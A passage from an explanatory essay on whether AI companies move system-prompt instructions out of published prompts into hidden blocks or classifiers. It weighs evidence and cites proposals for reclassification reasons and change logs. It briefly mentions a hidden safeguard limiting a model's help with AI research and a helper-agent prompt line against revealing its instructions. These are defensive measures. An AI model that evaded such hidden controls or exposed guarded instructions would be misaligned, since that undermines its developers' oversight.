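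The study by Das and colleagues shows that when a disclosure rule applies only to one category, information can leave the record when an entry changes category. It does not prove that agencies reclassified systems to avoid questions. The study examined only what agencies wrote, and the government had changed the definition of the highest category between the two lists, so some of the moves may have been correct. Agencies also face different pressures from companies, but a prompt archive that covers only the "core" prompt could lose information in a similar way. The researchers recommend permanent identifiers, a reason for every reclassification, and labels that distinguish a missing answer from one that is no longer required. Anthropic could apply the last of these to a deleted passage by stating whether it had dropped the rule or moved it elsewhere.

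Several cases at AI companies fit the critics' argument, but each has another explanation. Anthropic may have moved Claude's rules on ending conversations from the published prompt to an unpublished block, though the evidence is Claude's own description. If it did, the reason may have been to organize a long prompt better. Anthropic's plan to weaken Fable 5's help with AI research included altering the prompt out of sight, but the company said it chose a hidden safeguard because that let it launch quickly and block fewer harmless requests. The prompts for xAI's companion characters were probably never in the repository, perhaps because a different team built them. In the code for Grok Build, xAI's programming tool, Willison noticed that the prompt for helper agents has a line against revealing their instructions, while the main prompt does not. Since xAI published both prompts, this looks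 more like carelessness than concealment.

No public evidence shows that a company moved an instruction to keep people from reading it. Establishing this would require internal records of where the instruction was before and after publication began, and preferably messages explaining the move. Regulators and courts can demand such records, but outside researchers cannot.

Abraham and Bucknall expect companies to resist rules on disclosing changes, partly because silent updates give them flexibility. They point out that makers of aircraft, drugs and medical devices already work under formal rules for disclosing and rechecking changes, but they don't claim that AI carries the same risks. Under their proposed log of component changes, a company that moved an instruction from its prompt to a classifier would have to log a change to both, which would attract more attention than leaving the instruction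 in the prompt.
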